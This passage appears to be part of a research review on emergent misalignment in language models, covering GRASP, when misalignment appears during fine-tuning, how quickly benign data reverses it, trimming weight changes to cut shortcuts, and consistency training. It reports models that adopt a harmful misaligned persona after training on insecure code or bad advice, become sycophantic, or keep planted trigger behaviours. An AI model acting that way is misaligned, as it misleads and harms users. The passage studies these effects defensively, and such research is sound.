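To turn this into a method, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which writes a change in a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activations and adds to one direction in the output, and its singular value gives its size. They prove that the largest piece approximates the persona. The match between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

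1 − 2m / (a√r)

minus a sampling error that shrinks with more data. Here m is the size of the average task gradient, a the size of the average persona gradient and r the number of directions in the task. If a is five times m and r is 16, the match is at least 0.9. If a equals m, the guarantee drops to 0.5.

The proof assumes that a is much larger than m, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not measure the two gradients separately. The proof also sums the gradients as though the persona's contribution stayed constant, when it should shrink as the model assigns the persona a higher probability. The general idea has some independent support. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues found that training a model on a text with a surprising keyword affected more of its other answers than training on one with a less surprising keyword.

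### Blocking the persona

The method, called GRASP, first fine-tunes the model as usual with low-rank adapters. It finds the largest component of each weight change, then discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again from the original model. At every step of the second run, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along those components. The model can still use the persona as it did before fine-tuning, but training cannot strengthen that use in the same way.

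Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on insecure code with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. They compared it with a similar method that finds the persona from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned.

| Training | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | Misaligned, all answers | Writes insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction blocked, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
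| Labelled direction blocked, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Removing incoherent answers lowers the ordinary model's rate of misaligned answers from 59.1% to 4.0%, so 4.0% is the better baseline for judging GRASP. Finding no misaligned answers in 800 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

The rows for the labelled direction come closest to measuring speed. Blocking that direction kept misalignment low for one epoch, but most of it returned in the second, apparently because the model learned the persona along other directions. The amounts of training are hard to compare because the paper describes the ordinary run of 750 steps as about two epochs, but its stated batch size of 32 would make it four.

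The other two tests used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the model was trained on bad medical advice, about 20 of its 800 answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with about 5 under GRASP. It followed the style of the medical data equally well with and without GRASP. Removing the persona's direction from the finished model's activations, instead of using GRASP, left even fewer misaligned answers, but the model refused 65 of the 800 questions and became much worse at the medical task.

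For the last test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose by 13.7 points with ordinary training and 6.1 with GRASP. Both kinds of training made the financial advice worse. Its score for substance, out of 5, fell from 1.69 in the original model to 0.77 with ordinary training and 0.99 with GRASP. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the advice as improved because GRASP scored higher than ordinary training, but this may be partly because GRASP changed the model less.

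All these results concern prevention. GRASP returns to the original weights, so it doesn't measure how long it takes to remove a persona that the model has already learned.

### When the broad behaviour appears

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tracked the behaviour while fine-tuning 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Training was one pass through 5,400 examples in batches of 128, or about 40 steps.

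Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned than their controls in both runs. Three others did so in one run. The table shows the last checkpoint at which the difference was not yet statistically significant.

| Model | Last safe step | Examples seen | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B), first run | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
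| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B), second run | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, base version | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B), base version | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |

Installation therefore took more than 1,000 distinct examples, each seen once. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last step before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from continuing to train after the task is nearly learned, and they recommend stopping early.

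This order may be compatible with the argument about surprise, even though that argument implies that a persona with large gradients should appear early. The persona's probability may rise steadily from the start but become high enough to show up in behaviour only late. Suppose its probability starts at 0.01%, and training raises its log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by 1 every five steps. This makes its probability about 0.5% after 20 steps and 23% after 40. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 720 completions per model, and at 0.5% only about four of them would come from the harmful persona.

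One of their own results supports this explanation. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B model behaved much like the fully trained one, so part of the change was already in place at the "safe" step. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 model did about as well as its secure-code control.

For GPT-4o, where intermediate checkpoints were not available, lowering the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. In the linear model, a lower learning rate with the same number of steps has the same effect as stopping early.

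Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models are more susceptible, and saw no consistent effect below 200 billion parameters. The effect of size probably depends on the data and the test, since Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw misaligned answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model after training it on medical advice.

### Reversal with a few hundred examples

Removal can apparently take fewer examples than installation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restores its alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein's models needed between about 1,000 and 4,600 examples to become measurably misaligned. The two papers used different models, training settings and tests, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

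New training should change a persona more easily than it changes a model's reliance on a marker that is missing from the new photographs. A persona affects every answer the model gives, so a benign answer to almost any question is evidence against a harmful persona.

A minimal model in which training changes only the log-odds of the persona suggests that the visible behaviour disappears much sooner than the persona itself. If p is the persona's probability, a harmful example raises the log-odds by 1 − p and a benign one lowers them by p, so benign examples have less effect as p falls.

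| Stage | Change in the persona's probability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 0.1% to 10% | 4.8 |
| Installation | 0.1% to 30% | 6.5 |
| Removal | 30% to 10% | 8.0 |
| Removal | 30% to 1% | 100 |
| Removal | 30% to 0.1% | 1,000 |

With a threshold of 10%, installation and removal take similar amounts of training, but returning the persona to its original probability takes about 150 times as long as installing it. A test that finds no misaligned answers in a few hundred attempts cannot distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero, so a model that realigns quickly by this measure may still be more likely to adopt the persona than it was before fine-tuning.

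If misalignment leaves a trace in a model after realignment, a second round of misaligning and realigning it would go faster than the first. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tests such cycles and finds that the results depend on superficial properties of the training text. When the researchers evened out these properties but kept the meaning, models could again switch between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They also found no sudden internal change that reliably predicted when misalignment would begin. Claims that misalignment is permanent or easy to reverse therefore need support from more than one dataset.

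Behaviours that depend on a trigger may be much harder to reverse, because planted ones can survive later training in which the trigger is absent.

### Cutting down the weight change

A shortcut can also be reduced without further training. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of three models with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters. Their four datasets were CivilComments, MultiNLI, a set of claims to check against evidence, and a set of question pairs to classify as paraphrases or not. Word overlap is the spurious feature in the last three.

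One method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in each weight matrix and splits the difference into pieces by singular value decomposition. It then adds only the largest pieces back to the original weights. If a change had four pieces of sizes 5, 3, 1 and 1, keeping half would leave those of sizes 5 and 3. The best results in the experiments came from keeping 5% to 20% of the pieces.

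The measure of reliance was the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails. When overall accuracy was allowed to drop by at most two points, the gap shrank in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The reduction ranged from 23% for the 1-billion-parameter model on MultiNLI to 68% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model on CivilComments. The abstract reports a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold.

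Keeping the smallest pieces or a random selection worked less well, so the order of the pieces matters. Training with low-rank adapters from the start did not help, even though it also limits the number of pieces.

Part of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its original weights. Sun and Troitskii showed this with film reviews in which a marker appeared at the start of every negative review and no positive one. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on balanced data. As they removed more of the weight change, its accuracy rose towards 87%, the original model's score, and the gap closed. They acknowledge that some of the same reversion may occur on the other datasets. Shrinking the entire weight change by a constant factor would be a useful comparison.

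The method cuts down the weights without group labels, but Sun and Troitskii chose how much to keep by testing on data balanced between groups. An engineer who does not know the spurious feature cannot choose the amount this way. Sun and Troitskii also tested only the end state and did not retrain the reduced models, so it is unclear how quickly the shortcut would return.

Sun and Troitskii's results seem to contradict those of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues. Sun and Troitskii found the task in the largest piece of the weight change, while Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found the spurious feature there. The type of correlation could explain the difference. The harmful persona is present in every example and always pushes the weights in the same direction. In CivilComments, mentions of a social group go with toxic labels only some of the time, so their pushes partly cancel. In the linear model too,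 the initial push on a spurious feature is proportional to ρ. The amount of freedom in training also differed. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used low-rank adapters, and Sun and Troitskii saw no such benefit from limiting the rank with adapters of that kind.

If the strength of the correlation (ρ) determines where the shortcut appears in the decomposition, raising ρ within a single dataset should move the shortcut from the small components to the large ones. Until someone tests this, researchers can't assume that a shortcut of unknown strength will be at either end.

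### Training a model on its own answers

Developers often fine-tune language models on the models' own answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) examines consistency training, a group of such methods that reward a model for giving consistent answers. Africa and Mani planted faults in seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured each fault before and after consistency training.

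One fault was a shortcut in restaurant reviews. In the first round of training, reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have a score of 3 or 4, and the test reversed this relationship. Methods that generate new training answers reduced the fault in 50% of 173 runs, the rate expected by chance, and the average change was under four points. This is to be expected if the model uses the shortcut to label the new data, because those data then contain the old correlation.

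Two other methods train the model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. One reduced the fault by 13.2 points on average and the other increased it by 9.5, but neither change was statistically significant.

Emergent misalignment responded differently, falling in 72% of 160 runs with the methods that generate answers. Training on only the single most likely answer to each question also reduced it in 80% of 20 runs, so selecting among several answers was not essential, although the average reduction was only 0.8 points. If the harmful persona produces a minority of a model's answers, the most likely answer will usually not be one of them, so training on the most likely answers makes the persona rarer.

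A third fault, sycophancy, is also a shortcut in the sense used here. Africa and Mani trained the models on maths problems in which the user proposed an answer that was always correct, so a model could succeed by agreeing every time. The models then agreed with users who were wrong. Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs and often made it worse. Sycophancy increased by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

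The difference between sycophancy and emergent misalignment fits the pattern seen with other kinds of new data. A model that nearly always agrees with the user generates more examples of agreement, none of which contradict the shortcut. Africa and Mani compared the models only before and after consistency training, so they did not measure how many examples it takes to strengthen sycophancy or weaken the misaligned persona.
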